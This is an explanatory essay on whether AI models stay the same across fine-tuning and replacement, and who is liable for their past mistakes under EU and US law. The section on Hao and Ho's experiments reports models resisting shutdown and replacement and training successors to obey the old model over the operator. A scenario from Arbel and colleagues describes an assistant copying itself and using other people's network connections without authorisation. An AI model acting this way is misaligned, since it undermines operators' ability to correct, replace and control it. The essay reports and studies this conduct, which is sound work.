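The instance-persona view has strange consequences for blame. Suppose a user talks Wren into playing a reckless doctor who recommends a dangerous dose, and then talks it back into its usual character. If this changed the persona and not just the role, the restored Wren would be innocent of the advice given a few lines earlier, even though it still has access to the states behind that advice. Beckmann and Butlin see this continued access as a drawback of the view. They also mention Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose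 personality changed after an iron rod went through his brain. People who knew him said he was "no longer Gage", but he is usually considered the same man.

On the model-persona view, the March mind could outlast the March conversation, but not the replacement of the model. The view also requires personas to have fairly definite boundaries, and the evidence that they do is still partial.

In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) argue against Birch that a character could be a continuous, minded entity even if several models help produce it. If so, Wren's character could survive the change in June. But if a competitor copied Wren's name and friendly manner, its assistant wouldn't be responsible for the wrong answer, because the manner had nothing to do with the mistake.

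### What survives fine-tuning and replacement

The table applies these accounts to Wren, along with the idea that "Wren" refers to a family of models. Defenders of these views mostly don't discuss responsibility for past acts, so the last column is extrapolation.

| What "Wren" refers to | After fine-tuning | After replacement | Could it answer in September for March? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Strictly, a different set | The old set exists if the firm kept a copy | Only if the firm runs the old set again |
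| The hardware | Unchanged | Unchanged | No; it may have handled one message among millions |
| The virtual instance | Ends | Ends | No |
| The thread | Continues if the conversation does | Continues if the conversation does | Only in the reopened March conversation |
| A persona in one model | May survive | Ends | Only if the firm runs the old model again |
| A character across models | Survives if the character does | Survives if the character does | It could apologise, but a shared character doesn't show who did the act |
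| The model family | Survives | Survives if the new model belongs to it | It lasts longest but makes no decisions as a whole |

The AI entities most like minds tend not to last long enough to answer for an old mistake. A model family can last for decades, but it is no more an agent than a line of kings is. A company is unusual in having both a long life and a way of making decisions.

### Training a model to say what it is

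Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, show why Wren's own reply would be weak evidence of whether it is the same assistant that gave the answer in March.

One study fine-tuned five openly available models to identify with one of five things: their weights, the process running the current conversation, their model family, their goal or their preferences. Each version was trained on 1,200 short dialogues about what "I" refers to and when it ends. For example, a version might learn that it is its weights and ends when no copy of them exists. Another AI model checked the dialogues to make sure none stated or implied a preference, intention or value judgement.

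The researchers then described situations and asked the models to choose. In one, an operator wanted to replace the model's weights and delete every copy of the old ones, but left the decision to the model. The other situations involved ending its current process, its family, its goal or its preferences.

| What the model learned to call itself | Change in how often it refused to end that thing | Called an identical copy itself | Chose to train its successor as its continuation |
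|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no added training) | – | under 1% | 4% |
| Its weights | +45 points | 70% | 11% |
| Its current process | +52 points | 0% | 10% |
| Its model family | +27 points | 39% | 48% |
| Its goal | +8 points | 80% | 44% |
| Its preferences | +24 points | 83% | 43% |

The training didn't make the models resist change in general. Those that identified with their family became 17 to 35 points less likely to refuse the other changes. Models that identified with their weights usually accepted shutdown if an identical copy would take over (74%), but rarely if an unrelated model would (18%).

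The last column comes from a scenario in which the model was developing its own successor. It could train the successor as its continuation, make it obey the old model and its backup ahead of the operator, or make it follow the operator. Models without the added training chose to make it follow the operator 96% of the time, compared with 41–46% for those that identified with their family, goal or preferences. In another scenario, the models could change the mix of training data that would shape a successor's idea of itself. They raised the share of data for their own self-conception to half in 67–88% of responses, depending on the version.

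The models made these choices in hypothetical situations and had no means to copy themselves or train anything. Hao and Ho trained each version only once. One of the original models reached a decision in only 9 of 64 responses about replacing its weights, so its starting point is uncertain. But refusals to end whatever the model had learned to call itself increased in nearly all the comparisons.

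*The Artificial Self* (Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues, 2026) also argues that a model's picture of itself affects its behaviour. So these self-descriptions matter for safety, but they are weak evidence of responsibility. Wren's firm could train it to say "I gave you that answer and I'm sorry" or "that was a different model", and might choose whichever the firm's lawyers preferred, but neither statement would change what happened in March.

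When a bank advertises its founding date, the people who run it have chosen to claim its history and could have decided not to. But if Wren claims a history because its developer trained it to, any commitment this creates belongs to the developer.

### Old models, copies and memory

A company can replace a model without destroying it. In November 2025 Anthropic published commitments on preserving the models it retires, and Hao and Ho describe these as treating the preservation of weights as a matter of model welfare. Stored weights can also help people investigate old complaints. If Wren's firm kept the old weights, system prompt and tools, an investigator could ask the old Wren about the two medicines a thousand times and count the wrong answers.

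A stored model can run again in full working order beside its successor. The nearest corporate parallel is the shell of IG Farben, but it could no longer do what the old company did. Any rule that transfers responsibility from the old model to the new one because the old one has gone would have to account for the possibility that the old one is run again.

A company's branches can also contradict each other, but its managers can find out and resolve the contradiction. Copies of a model have no way to do this unless somebody builds one. Beckmann and Butlin imagine two users telling separate copies of Aura credible but conflicting things. On the model-persona view, a single mind may then believe both. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to a person believing different things at different times, but a person can usually remember the earlier belief and correct it.

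Wren's lack of memory is a further problem. Unless the product supplies notes or a transcript, a model has no record of its earlier conversations, even if its weights haven't changed. JPMorgan Chase, by contrast, could search its predecessors' archives. Wren's firm may have logs of the March conversation, but then the firm, rather than Wren, can find out what happened and explain it.

### Whether companies are a good model for AI

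In *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) think it is a mistake to compare AI systems to companies, mainly because a company consists of human agents and acts only through them, while an AI system does neither.

They imagine a racist programmer who writes software that approves mortgages. The programmer later gives up his racist beliefs, but the software keeps rejecting the same people. They argue that if every member of a racist group gave up their racist beliefs, the group would change too, and its members would begin to remove its racist rules.

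This is somewhat optimistic about groups, since a bank's old lending formula can survive for years among well-meaning staff who never examine it. But the staff can change the formula themselves, whereas somebody outside the software has to correct the software. This difference also affects punishment, because a fine can push a company's shareholders and managers to reform it, but an AI system has no members to respond. Bhargava and Velasquez ask whether punishing a self-driving car would mean giving it a virus.

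They also doubt that companies are to blame in the first place. If the members who brought about a wrong are to blame, they argue, the company had no control over it, so it has an excuse. If no member is to blame, it doesn't follow that the company is. They compare this second case to one in which a Mafia boss plans to kill a man, but the boss's toddler shoots the man first, thinking the gun is a toy. The boss wanted the man dead but didn't murder him.

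A company's rules and incentives also shape what its members do, so the claim that companies have no control is too strong. Bhargava and Velasquez leave open the possibility that AI systems can be responsible. They think it may be easier to argue for this directly than to begin with companies.

List defends the comparison. He accepts that an AI system has no human members, but thinks this makes its acts even harder to reduce to human acts. Parents shape their children but aren't normally responsible for what those children do as adults. Similarly, people are responsible for what an AI system does only to the extent that they knowingly operated it, authorised its use or designed it. This may leave a responsibility gap like the one after the ferry sinking.

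List thinks an AI system could fill that gap only if it were a moral agent, and that one test of this is whether others can challenge its decisions with moral reasons and get a reasoned response. Companies can pass this test through ethics committees and compliance departments, and he sees no reason in principle why AI systems couldn't pass it some other way.

This is a reasonable case for judging both by the same conditions, but it leaves open how to count AI systems and how long each one lasts. A virtual instance might respond well to moral reasons and still cease to exist when the user closes the conversation.

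List's practical proposal partly avoids the problem. He would allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if either the system is fit to be held responsible or legal representatives take full responsibility for it. Their responsibility could last through any number of model changes. For Wren, the obvious representative is the software firm, which was the same legal person in March and September.

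## Who is liable when a model is modified or replaced

Replacing the model in June doesn't release the software firm behind Wren from the user's claim. The same is true of any developer, because courts can hold only people and organisations liable. A company still owes its debts after it retires a model, just as a car maker does after it discontinues a car.

Liability is harder to assign when several companies were involved. Wren's firm may have fine-tuned a model that another company trained, and a third company may later have bought the business. The European Union has detailed rules on modified AI systems, but many of them determine who has to test and document a system, not who has to compensate the people it harms.

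### When a changed system counts as new

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control parts of some medical devices. Before selling one, the provider (usually the developer) must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets requirements including those for accuracy, data quality and human oversight.

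A later change is a "substantial modification" if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. The modified system then counts as new and needs a new assessment. If another company made the change, that company becomes the provider.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper with input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, gives the example of a retailer that uses AI to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also starts using the system to assess existing staff for promotion, and adds a tool that analyses videos of candidates, it has probably made a substantial modification. It is less clear whether the vendor makes one by replacing the underlying language model. This could greatly affect accuracy, but it might not count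 if the vendor planned for it in the original assessment. Providers therefore have a reason to describe their future changes broadly at the start. In June 2026 the European Commission was still preparing guidelines on which changes count as substantial.

Harm can also come from a system that nobody has changed. CERRE imagines a hospital where one system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that rating to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The provider of the first system retrains it on newer patients, as planned, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. But the alarm system was tested with the old ratings, so it may work less well with the new ones. Neither system has undergone a substantial modification, even if the combination has become more dangerous.

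In July 2026 the European Union postponed the high-risk rules. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems of a type already on the market by then can stay on sale without meeting the new requirements, as long as their design doesn't change significantly. A firm may therefore want to call its updated product the same one when claiming this exemption, but a different one when somebody complains about an old mistake.

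### The one-third rule for general-purpose models

Different rules cover general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and are built into other companies' products. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute (the number of arithmetic operations) as training the original model did.

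Suppose a developer called Halden trained the base model behind Wren with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the threshold is 10²⁴ operations. If Wren's firm fine-tunes the model with 6 × 10²¹ operations, or 0.2% of the original compute, it doesn't become a provider of the model. If it uses 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, or 40%, it becomes a provider, but its duties cover only the modification.

The threshold doesn't apply to Halden itself. The law firm Orrick explains in *EU Commission* (2025) that any further development by the original provider after a model's main training run, including fine-tuning, is part of the same model's life and "never a new model". The same fine-tuning could therefore produce a new model if Wren's firm did it but not if Halden did. This is a sensible way to divide up paperwork, since Halden already has duties for the model, but it doesn't establish whether the model that made a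 mistake still exists.

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, object that compute is a poor guide to risk because even a little fine-tuning can make a model behave much worse. They propose that a modifier should also become a provider if a structured review of the likely consequences finds a major new risk. Fine-tuning on a small but badly biased dataset would count, as would a system prompt telling the model to produce hate speech, though rewriting a system prompt usually would not. They would generally treat a distilled model as entirely new, especially if a different company made it.

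They were responding to a draft of the Commission's guidelines, and the final version kept the compute threshold for modifiers. Their test would catch more of the dangerous changes, but a small firm could estimate its compute much more easily than it could predict what its fine-tuning might do.

### Ferrario's criteria for the same AI system

In *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, the philosopher Andrea Ferrario (2025) argues that the AI Act implicitly relies on a theory of identity, and he tries to supply one. He rejects the common view that human-made objects have no proper conditions for remaining the same thing. He regards retraining as part of the nature of AI systems, so an account of their identity has to allow for it.

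On his account, an AI system at one time is the same system as one at a later time if and only if three things match:

- *Its function*, meaning the technical task its designers made it for, such as sorting patients by priority.
- *Its trustworthiness profile*, meaning the set of requirements it has to meet to work properly, such as accuracy, fairness and being able to explain its results.
- *Its trustworthiness level*, meaning how well it meets those requirements overall.

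The level of accuracy can be a broad band, such as high, medium or low. A system still exists after a small drop in accuracy within its band, but it ceases to exist if its accuracy falls into a lower one.

Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, applies the criteria to a hospital system that gives emergency patients high or low priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease hits older people hardest, so the system's training data no longer match the patients arriving. The provider retrains the system every night for about a month, adds constraints to reduce age bias, and has it explain what would have changed each patient's priority. The hospital's engineers make further changes without the provider's direct oversight. Clinicians then notice that the explanations have become useless. The provider insists it is still the same system, but many of the clinicians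 disagree.

Ferrario concludes that the original system no longer exists, unless the provider had planned for these changes. The new fairness constraints and explanations changed its profile, and he thinks the retraining probably reflects a drop in its level. That drop is doubtful, because he also describes the system's accuracy as stable, but on his criteria the change of profile is enough to support his conclusion.

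This is a useful way to decide when a system needs retesting, because evidence that the old version was safe may not apply to the new one. The provider has also sold licences to twelve healthcare institutions. Ferrario uses a similar test to decide whether two copies running at the same time are the same system, which could help a regulator decide whether a fault in one hospital's copy is a reason to investigate the others.

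But these criteria shouldn't settle liability for past harm. Suppose the system wrongly gives a patient low priority in the first week and she dies. If the provider changes the system's profile in the third week, her family's claim is as strong as before, because it depends on who supplied the system in the first week and what was wrong with it then. If another patient is harmed in the fifth week, a court would need to know whether the provider's retraining or the hospital's own changes caused the fault, and classifying the system as "new" wouldn't answer that.

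The criteria also have odd results for replaced models. If Wren's new model has the same function and requirements as the old one and performs in the same band, it is the same system, even if it shares no weights with the model that made the mistake. If it performs much better, the old system no longer exists. As with Diamantis's theory of corporate crime, a developer could end a faulty system's existence by improving it. Ferrario offers his account as an aid to auditing, so he doesn't have to accept that this would cancel a debt.

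### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products, expressly including software, and victims don't have to prove carelessness. It covers death, injury, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the loss or corruption of data that isn't used for work at all. Other harms, such as discrimination or defamation, fall under national law.

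The directive applies to products that go on the market after 8 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive, which didn't mention software. A correction in May 2026 moved the date by a day, because neither directive would have covered products released on 9 December.

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. If a country is late, a victim there generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company. National laws may also differ on one important defence. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but countries can remove this defence for certain products or keep existing laws that do so.

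Several of the directive's rules affect firms that modify or replace a model:

- *A later improvement* isn't enough to show that the earlier product was defective. Wren's correct answer in September therefore doesn't prove that it was defective in March, but nothing in the directive releases a manufacturer because it has since fixed the product.
- *Updates* remain the manufacturer's responsibility while it can still supply them. It can be liable for a defect that an update introduced, or for failing to provide an update that was necessary for safety.
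- *A modifier* counts as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market. It isn't liable if it proves that the defect relates to a part it didn't affect.
- *The final deadline* for claims is normally ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years for some injuries that take a long time to appear. For a substantially modified product, the period runs from the release of the modified version.

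The exemption for unaffected parts makes sense for a machine with a new motor, but it is hard to apply to a language model. Fine-tuning can slightly change weights throughout the model, so the modifier may not have left any separate part unchanged. A court might instead have to compare how the model behaved before and after fine-tuning.

Old models can also matter as evidence. If the user presents a plausible case, a court can order Wren's firm to disclose relevant evidence it holds, which could include the March weights. If the firm refuses, the court must presume that Wren was defective unless the firm proves otherwise. A firm that deleted the weights before any dispute cannot disclose them. But the court can still presume a defect if the user shows that one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

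Bad advice may also not count as a product defect at all. In 2021 the EU Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. Wren's firm might argue that its answer was also just information. The user could reply that Wren is software meant to produce safe answers. The user's argument seems better, but the 2021 case doesn't settle the question, because it concerned a printed newspaper and was decided under the old directive.

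### Dividing liability between the developer and the modifier

Hacker and Holweg argue that liability should depend on causation. Investigators would run the same tests on the original model and the modified one. If only the modified model produces the harmful output, the modifier would be liable. If the original produces it too, the original developer would be liable. If the modification made an existing problem worse, both may be liable.

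For instance, investigators might ask each model about the two medicines 1,000 times. If Halden's model gives the wrong answer 4 times and Wren's gives it 300 times, the fine-tuning probably caused the fault. If the figures are 290 and 300, the fault was almost certainly already in Halden's model. If they are 100 and 300, both companies contributed.

This only works if someone has kept the original model. Hacker and Holweg therefore suggest a voluntary repository where developers could deposit reference copies. Under a new law, courts could presume that a developer without a deposited copy was at fault, unless it could show in some other way that its original model didn't have the problem.

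The comparison is a good way to find where an error came from, but it doesn't show who should have prevented it. If Halden sold its model for writing code and warned customers not to use it for medical advice, Wren's firm should have tested it before offering it to patients, even if the error came from Halden's model. Hacker and Holweg partly allow for this, since they think a developer that gave adequate warnings generally isn't liable for risks that arise only from how someone else uses its model.

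The user also doesn't have to wait for the two companies to settle this. Under the directive, a manufacturer is liable for a defective component that it built into its product. Wren's firm sells Wren under its own name, so it probably can't send the user to Halden, even if Halden's model caused the error. It can pay the user and then try to recover the money from Halden. The law is less clear if a court decides that the firm modified Halden's product rather than making its own, because the firm could then try to use the exemption for parts that the modification didn't affect.

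### One mistake passed through five companies' hands

Suppose the following happens after the new directive takes effect:

1. Halden sells a base model that almost never makes the mistake about the two medicines.
2. Wren's firm fine-tunes it on faulty data, which introduces the mistake. Ana follows Wren's advice and ends up in hospital.
3. Another company, Tarn, trains a smaller model on Wren's answers without permission and sells it as its own assistant. Ben follows the same advice from Tarn's assistant.
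4. Wren's firm sells its whole business to Corvo for a fair price in cash, pays the money to its shareholders and dissolves. Corvo takes on no injury claims, and the two companies have no owners or directors in common. For a month it keeps running the old model, which harms Carla.
5. Corvo replaces the model with one that a supplier, Lindal, trained from scratch. It is still called Wren, and it gives Dev bad advice about a different medicine.

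The directive has no rule that passes liability to the buyer of a business. It allows countries to set up compensation schemes for victims when the liable company no longer exists, but victims must otherwise rely on national law. The rows on Ana's claim against Corvo therefore use the American tests for buyers of assets, as if the sale and the injury had happened in the United States. "Settled" means the rule is clear, but the victim would still have to prove the facts, including that the bad advice was a defect.

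| Claim | Likely result | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ana against Wren's firm, before it dissolves | The firm is liable, even if it has replaced the model | Settled |
| Ana against Halden | Fails, because the fine-tuning caused the mistake | Proposal by Hacker and Holweg |
| Ben against Tarn | Tarn is liable as the manufacturer of its own product | Settled |
| Ben against Wren's firm | Probably fails, because the firm didn't supply or approve Tarn's model | Inference |
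| Ana against Corvo, under the four traditional exceptions | Fails, because Corvo paid a fair price and the companies had no overlap or intent to cheat creditors | Settled |
| Ana against Corvo, under the product line rule | May succeed in the few states that have the rule | Inference |
| Ana against Corvo, if the two firms had merged | Corvo takes on the debt | Settled |
| Carla against Corvo | Corvo is liable, because it was selling Wren under a name it owned | Settled |
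| Dev against Corvo | Corvo is liable for the product it now sells | Settled |

Ana's claim under the product line rule is the hardest. The court's three reasons in the case of Herbert Ray's ladder all seem to apply to Corvo. Wren's firm no longer exists. Corvo bought the old weights and records, so it could have tested for dangerous answers and insured against the claims. It also kept the name because users trusted it.

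But an American court would first have to treat Wren as a product rather than a service, and whether AI systems are products is still disputed. Corvo could also argue that the new model is a different product. That argument looks weak, because Corvo ran the old model for a month and then replaced it under the same name. If installing a new model were enough to escape the rule, any buyer could escape it on the first day. Corvo would have a better case if it had bought only the name and never received the old model or its records.

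In the table, liability depends little on whether the old weights were kept. Tarn's model has Wren's mistake but none of its weights, and Tarn is liable because it sold the model. Corvo may still owe Ana money even though its new model has neither the old weights nor the old mistake. A model's descent mainly helps to show who caused an error, while the traditional tests of a buyer's liability depend on the price and the owners.

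### Orders to delete a model

The nearest AI counterpart to giving up an inherited benefit is an order to delete a model that a company built with data it had no right to use. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has obtained several of these orders.

In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had collected Facebook users' data by deception, to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it. The company had already filed for bankruptcy. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to delete models it had built with data collected from children without their parents' permission and to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

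The 2021 order against Everalbum is the most relevant to companies that change. Everalbum ran a photo storage app and used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition technology. By the time of the order, it had closed the app and was selling facial recognition under the name Paravision. The order required it to delete any models it had developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from the app's users. The order also bound its successors, so the company could not have avoided it by changing its name or being sold.

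In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to an order over its facial recognition system, which had wrongly identified customers as likely shoplifters. Rite Aid had to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and to tell third parties that had received the images to do the same.

Suppose Wren's firm had fine-tuned its model on stolen patient records. An order worded like Everalbum's would clearly cover the fine-tuned model, but not Halden's base model, which existed before anyone used the records. Corvo might have to obey the order as a successor, but it could keep using its new model unless Lindal had trained it on the old model's answers. Tarn's model is a harder case because it learned from the patient records only indirectly and Tarn wouldn't be a party to the order. To prove distillation, the regulator would also need Tarn's training records, since comparing weights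 doesn't reveal it. All of this is inference, because most of these orders were settlements and courts have had little chance to decide how far down a chain of models such orders reach.

Daniel Butt defends a duty on innocent beneficiaries of a wrong to give up their remaining gain to compensate the victim. Deletion is harsher than this and helps victims less. Suppose the patient records raised the value of a $10 million model by $200,000. On Butt's account, an innocent company that now held the model would owe the patients at most $200,000. Under deletion, the company could lose the whole model, or at least have to pay to train it again without the records, and the patients would receive nothing. But deletion has the advantage that nobody has to work out how much value the records added, which would be very difficult.

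These orders are also an imperfect parallel because they were mainly aimed at companies accused of the wrong, not at innocent companies that acquired a model later. For an innocent holder, the remedy should depend a lot on what the model still contains. If the model can reproduce patients' records, keeping it is like keeping Ben's mother's stolen painting, and the holder should delete it or remove the records, even if the holder paid a fair price for the model. If the records only made the model slightly better at answering questions, the case is more like Anna's bakery, and paying the patients would be a better remedy than destroying the model.

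## Companies run by AI systems that can be swapped

Wren's user has somebody to sue because people own and run the software firm. Some legal scholars now want the law to provide for something like Meir Dan-Cohen's imaginary corporation run entirely by computers. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. Like any other company, an A-corp would be a legal person with its own assets, and it would remain the same legal person however often its AI managers changed.

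### Two identity problems

Arbel and colleagues begin with a story set in 2030, in which a man lets an AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out small, cheap models to examine nearby routers. Three months later, FBI agents tell him his network has been using other people's connections, including a defence contractor's. The small models no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the program that approved the arrangement.

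The story raises two problems. The first, *thin identity*, is how to tie an AI's act to a human who may have to answer for it, much as banks have to know who their customers are. The second, *thick identity*, is how to sort AI systems into separate, lasting agents with coherent goals, so that the law can penalise the one that acted.

The legal scholar Jack Balkin thinks the key question for law is how to divide rights and duties among human beings, which requires only thin identity. Arbel and colleagues reply that this would be like holding Walmart liable, but never the employee, when an employee kills people. Walmart can't watch all its staff all the time, but the employee can choose not to kill. People who use AI agents can't review every decision either, since they use agents to avoid having to.

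To penalise the right AI, the law has to know which systems share goals. Arbel and colleagues compare this to a problem with identical twins. If one twin always gets the blame for what her sister does, and her sister doesn't care about her, punishment won't deter the guilty twin. If the twins want the same things and don't mind which of them gets them, punishing only one won't work, because she could confess to everything and give her sister all her money. The law should treat the first pair as two agents and the second pair as one. With AI systems it is hard to tell which case applies, and philosophers disagree about whether the agent is the weights, a conversation or a persona.

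### Why AI managers might choose like-minded colleagues

When someone sets up an A-corp, they give an AI manager a secret digital key. The manager can use it to spend the company's money and sign contracts, and can give other AIs limited permissions. For example, one AI might view network settings but not change them, while another could spend up to $100.

Each of the company's acts carries a digital certificate, which a bank or supplier can check against a public register. The register also lets people trace the company's human owners, which solves the "thin" problem of identifying the humans behind an AI's acts. If the certificate is valid, the company can't escape liability by saying that a subordinate AI exceeded its authority.

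Arbel and colleagues think this arrangement would also solve the thick problem, without anyone having to work out each AI's goals. Whatever its goals, an AI needs resources to achieve them, including the computing power it runs on, and it would hold those resources through the A-corp. If the manager gives full powers to an AI with different goals, that AI can spend everything on its own projects or get the company sued, and the manager has no legal way to recover the money. So the manager has a strong reason to share full powers only with AIs it is confident have the same goals.

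Suppose one copy of a model has instructions to book a flight to Istanbul and another has instructions to book one to Copenhagen. If the first copy holds the key, it might let the second research taxis to the airport but not buy tickets. It could extend those permissions as it came to trust the second copy.

Managers will sometimes choose badly, but Arbel and colleagues expect competition to correct this. A company whose AIs work against each other will waste its money and eventually be unable to pay for computing power. Companies that pursue consistent goals will tend to survive, so the company becomes the stable agent even if its AIs are replaced.

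The argument about sharing power is plausible for AIs that plan ahead. The argument about competition gives less reason to expect good behaviour, because competition removes companies that lose money, and a company can make money from harm that nobody detects. Both arguments are strongest if the managing AI chooses its own successor, but the owner may replace it when a cheaper model comes out.

### Two replacements between a harm and a judgment

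Suppose an A-corp called Larch runs delivery vans and has $300,000. In January 2030 its manager, model A, cancels the brake inspections to save $30,000. This creates a 20% chance of an accident that would cause $250,000 of harm. In March the brakes fail on one of the vans, which hits a cyclist. The owner replaces model A with model B that autumn, and model B with model C in 2031. In 2032 a court awards the cyclist $250,000.

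*Compensation* works well here. The cyclist can find Larch and its owner through the register, and the certificate on the cancellation shows that it was Larch's act. Larch pays the $250,000 and has $50,000 left. Nobody has to decide whether model A still exists or whether model C is the same agent.

*Deterrence* is less certain, because it has to affect model A's decision in January 2030. Cancelling the inspections costs Larch $50,000 on average (20% of $250,000), so a manager that gave full weight to Larch's future money would spend the $30,000 to keep them. But model A may give less weight to money lost after its replacement. If it gives each later dollar a weight of *w*, between 0 and 1, it will keep the inspections only if *w* is above 0.6 (30,000 ÷ 50,000).

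Arbel and colleagues suggest that competition will favour AIs that care about their own A-corp. Such an AI would not see replacement as a defeat as long as the company kept pursuing the same goal. Hao and Ho's experiments, in which fine-tuning changed what models tried to preserve, suggest that developers might be able to train AI managers to care about their company in this way. Even if the managers didn't care, the judgment would give the owner a reason to choose a more careful model. But the law would then be influencing a human, whereas thick identity was supposed to let it influence the AI directly.

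The judgment doesn't show who deserves blame. Arbel and colleagues defend penalties only as a way to change behaviour, and their argument doesn't depend on AI systems being conscious. Larch might still qualify as a group agent on List's account if it could make moral judgements and act on them. If model A had chosen model B under Larch's own procedures, and model B had chosen model C, there would be a fairly good case that the same agent had survived. If the owner installed a model with quite different goals each time, the changes would look more like the hostile takeovers that Kendy Hess compares to brainwashing. Larch would owe the cyclist the same amount either way.

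### Shells, closures and copies

Larch's owner could have divided the business among ten A-corps with $30,000 each. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which the owner would normally lose only the money in the company that hit the cyclist. The cyclist would then get at most $30,000.

They reply that courts can already "pierce the veil" and make owners pay personally if a company has too little capital or is a cover for fraud. They want courts to do this aggressively with A-corps. Owners would also be liable for harm they ordered, and people who negligently create a harmful AI could be liable. They answer the worry that AIs will set up a new company for every task by pointing out that registration and capital cost money, and that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers.

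But an owner can avoid most of a claim without millions of companies. Arbel and colleagues cite *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a 1966 case about a New York man who had divided his taxis among ten companies with little insurance. The state's highest court held that this alone didn't make him personally liable. Compulsory insurance would protect a cyclist hit by a company's van more reliably than veil piercing would. Unlike a business customer, she can't refuse in advance to deal with a company that has too little money.

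The owner could also take out the money and close Larch in 2031. Arbel and colleagues discuss closure mainly as a problem for the AIs, whose goals the owner may not share. They think the owner of a successful company might prefer to keep its AIs working by paying them a kind of salary, which they could spend on their own goals. This could give a manager a reason to protect the company, but it wouldn't help a cyclist whose claim came after the closure. She would have to rely on the laws against moving money out of creditors' reach, or on successor liability if another company had taken over the vans.

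If Larch stays open and pays, model C has to manage with $50,000 because of a decision it didn't make. This seems less unfair than making innocent human staff bear the cost, unless AI systems have interests of their own. The effect on safety is more worrying, because Larch now can't lose more than $50,000. If model C faces the same choice about brakes, the average cost of cancelling the inspections is only $10,000, and a manager that cared only about Larch's money would cancel them. The first judgment therefore makes a second accident more likely, unless the owner adds money or the law requires insurance.

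Another problem is that copies of model A may be managing thousands of other companies. Arbel and colleagues say their proposal works whether or not an AI cares about its copies, as long as the copies are "contained within the same A-corp". If copies in different companies share a goal, they are like the twins who don't mind which of them succeeds, and a judgment against Larch takes only a tiny part of the resources serving that goal. Arbel and colleagues list evasion by switching identities and catastrophic one-off harms among the important objections but don't directly answer either.

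The proposal also assumes that AIs respond to losing assets. Arbel and colleagues argue that an AI will do so if it pursues results and changes course when one route becomes harder, as today's agents do when a tool fails. It does not need to feel fear or want money. Their online simulation lets readers watch language models change their behaviour as legal penalties change.

The simulation is some evidence that models respond to immediate penalties. It is weaker evidence of how a model would behave as a manager that makes thousands of decisions a day and faces a small risk of a lawsuit in two years. A model whose goals change with every new task may also have no lasting goal that a fine could obstruct.

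### Argentina's bill

The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued that algorithms should be banned from running businesses because such companies would be useful mostly for crime. Argentina's government has moved to allow such companies. On 29 May 2026, it sent Congress a bill to replace the country's 1972 companies law.

The bill would allow an "automated company", which does business through AI agents or other autonomous software and needs no employees for its ordinary operations. According to *Milei y el proyecto para crear empresas dirigidas por IA* (Abel, 2026), the company would have to declare this in its charter and include the word "Automatizada" in its name. It would be liable with its own assets for harm its AI agents caused, so replacing the agents would not cancel a victim's claim.

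In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog), Arbel, Goldstein and Salib support that liability rule but think victims may not be able to use it. The bill requires a name, but it has no register of digital keys and doesn't require companies to disclose their real owners, so a victim might never discover which company's agents caused the harm.

The bill also covers decentralised autonomous organisations, which run partly or wholly through rules in shared software. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* that this form would still need a human legal representative. It would also need a human promoter with unlimited liability for the organisation's obligations at formation. The promoter's liability might not help someone the organisation injured years later.

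President Javier Milei and his deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, defended the plan in the *Financial Times* by comparing it to the founding of the Dutch East India Company in 1602. Abel notes that the Dutch company also took part in the slave trade. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that legal personhood would give AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems. Arbel and colleagues answer that AI agents are entering those systems anyway, and that registration and revocable credentials would make the agents easier to control.

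Sturzenegger told senators in June that there was no reason to think these companies would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). Critics raised concerns about responsibility, state oversight, money laundering and jobs (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*). *Noticias del día* (Diario Judicial, 2026) identified the most delicate legal problem as how to attribute intentions and responsibility, and how to prove a case, when a business has no human operators.

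The government gave way on part of this in August. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reports that Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party in the Senate, promised a change that would require a responsible natural or legal person. The newspaper concludes that this rules out companies with no human involvement. But a "legal person" can be another company, so the final wording would have to ensure that the chain of responsibility ends with a human being.

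A separate bill in the lower house, the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, also covers automated companies but adds provisions on human responsibility and on identifying real owners. The government's bill was still in a Senate committee in late August, and Abel described it as still there in October.

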